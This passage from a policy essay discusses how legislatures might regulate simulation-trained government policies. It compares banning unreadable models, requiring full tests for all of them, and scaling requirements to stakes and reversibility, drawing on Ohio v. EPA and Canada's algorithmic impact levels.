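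A later case, *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), suggests less patience from the courts. The Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan that the Environmental Protection Agency had designed for 23 states, after other courts had put the plan on hold in 12 of them. Five of the nine justices thought the agency had probably failed to explain why the same emission limits still made sense for the remaining states. Their objection is close to what a robustness test checks, which is whether a policy still works when its assumptions change. An agency that adopts a learned rule should expect opponents to raise the same issue in their public comments, and it will be safer if it has already run the test.

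### Three possible regimes

A legislature could ban unreadable policies, allow them but require full tests of every policy, or scale its requirements to the stakes and to how easily officials can undo a mistake. The table applies each approach to four policies.

| Policy | Only readable policies allowed | Full tests for all, unreadable policies allowed | Requirements scaled to stakes and reversibility |
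|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that adjusts the timing of traffic lights | Banned | Full tests first | Short tests, then a trial at a few junctions |
| Neural network that sets a catch limit | Banned | Full tests first | Full tests, a second team's model and a fallback rule |
| Readable points score for organs | Allowed without tests | Full tests first | Full tests, outside review and early monitoring by group |
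| Readable income tax schedule | Allowed without tests | Full tests first | Full tests and a gradual introduction |

The ban gives the worst results here. It rules out the traffic network, whose mistakes officials could spot and reverse within hours, provided a separate device stops conflicting lights from turning green together. But it allows an organ score that could lead to deaths. The ban would make more sense for decisions about individuals, where a person needs to find the error in their case and appeal.

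Requiring full tests for every policy would catch more faults and give agencies a fair way to compare simple and complex policies, but it would also cause delays. A small town that wants to adjust its bus timetable can't pay two teams to build rival simulators, so it would either abandon the change or treat the tests as a formality.

Scaling the requirements to a system's impact avoids both problems, and Canada already does this for decisions about individuals. In the 2023 text of its directive, four impact levels range from brief, reversible effects to irreversible, perpetual ones. At the lowest level, the system may decide without a person and needs no expert review. At the highest, a person must make the final decision, at least two experts must review the system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve it. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*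 says that amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

When requirements scale with the stakes, someone has to assign each project a level, and an agency in a hurry has an incentive to choose a low one. Canada uses a scored questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, carrying out the required safeguards does not lower a project's level, so a department can't get a lower one by promising careful monitoring. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact and requires officials to explain in writing why one is not. Both methods would work for general rules too.

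A scaled regime for simulation-trained policies would also need to account for how well anyone can check the simulator. A traffic department can compare its simulator with real traffic every day, but a finance ministry may wait ten years to learn how people respond to a new tax, so a tax policy belongs at a higher level than its stakes alone would suggest. For the policies that are hardest to check, the legislature could also require a readable rule unless the agency shows that an unreadable one does substantially better in a model built by another team.
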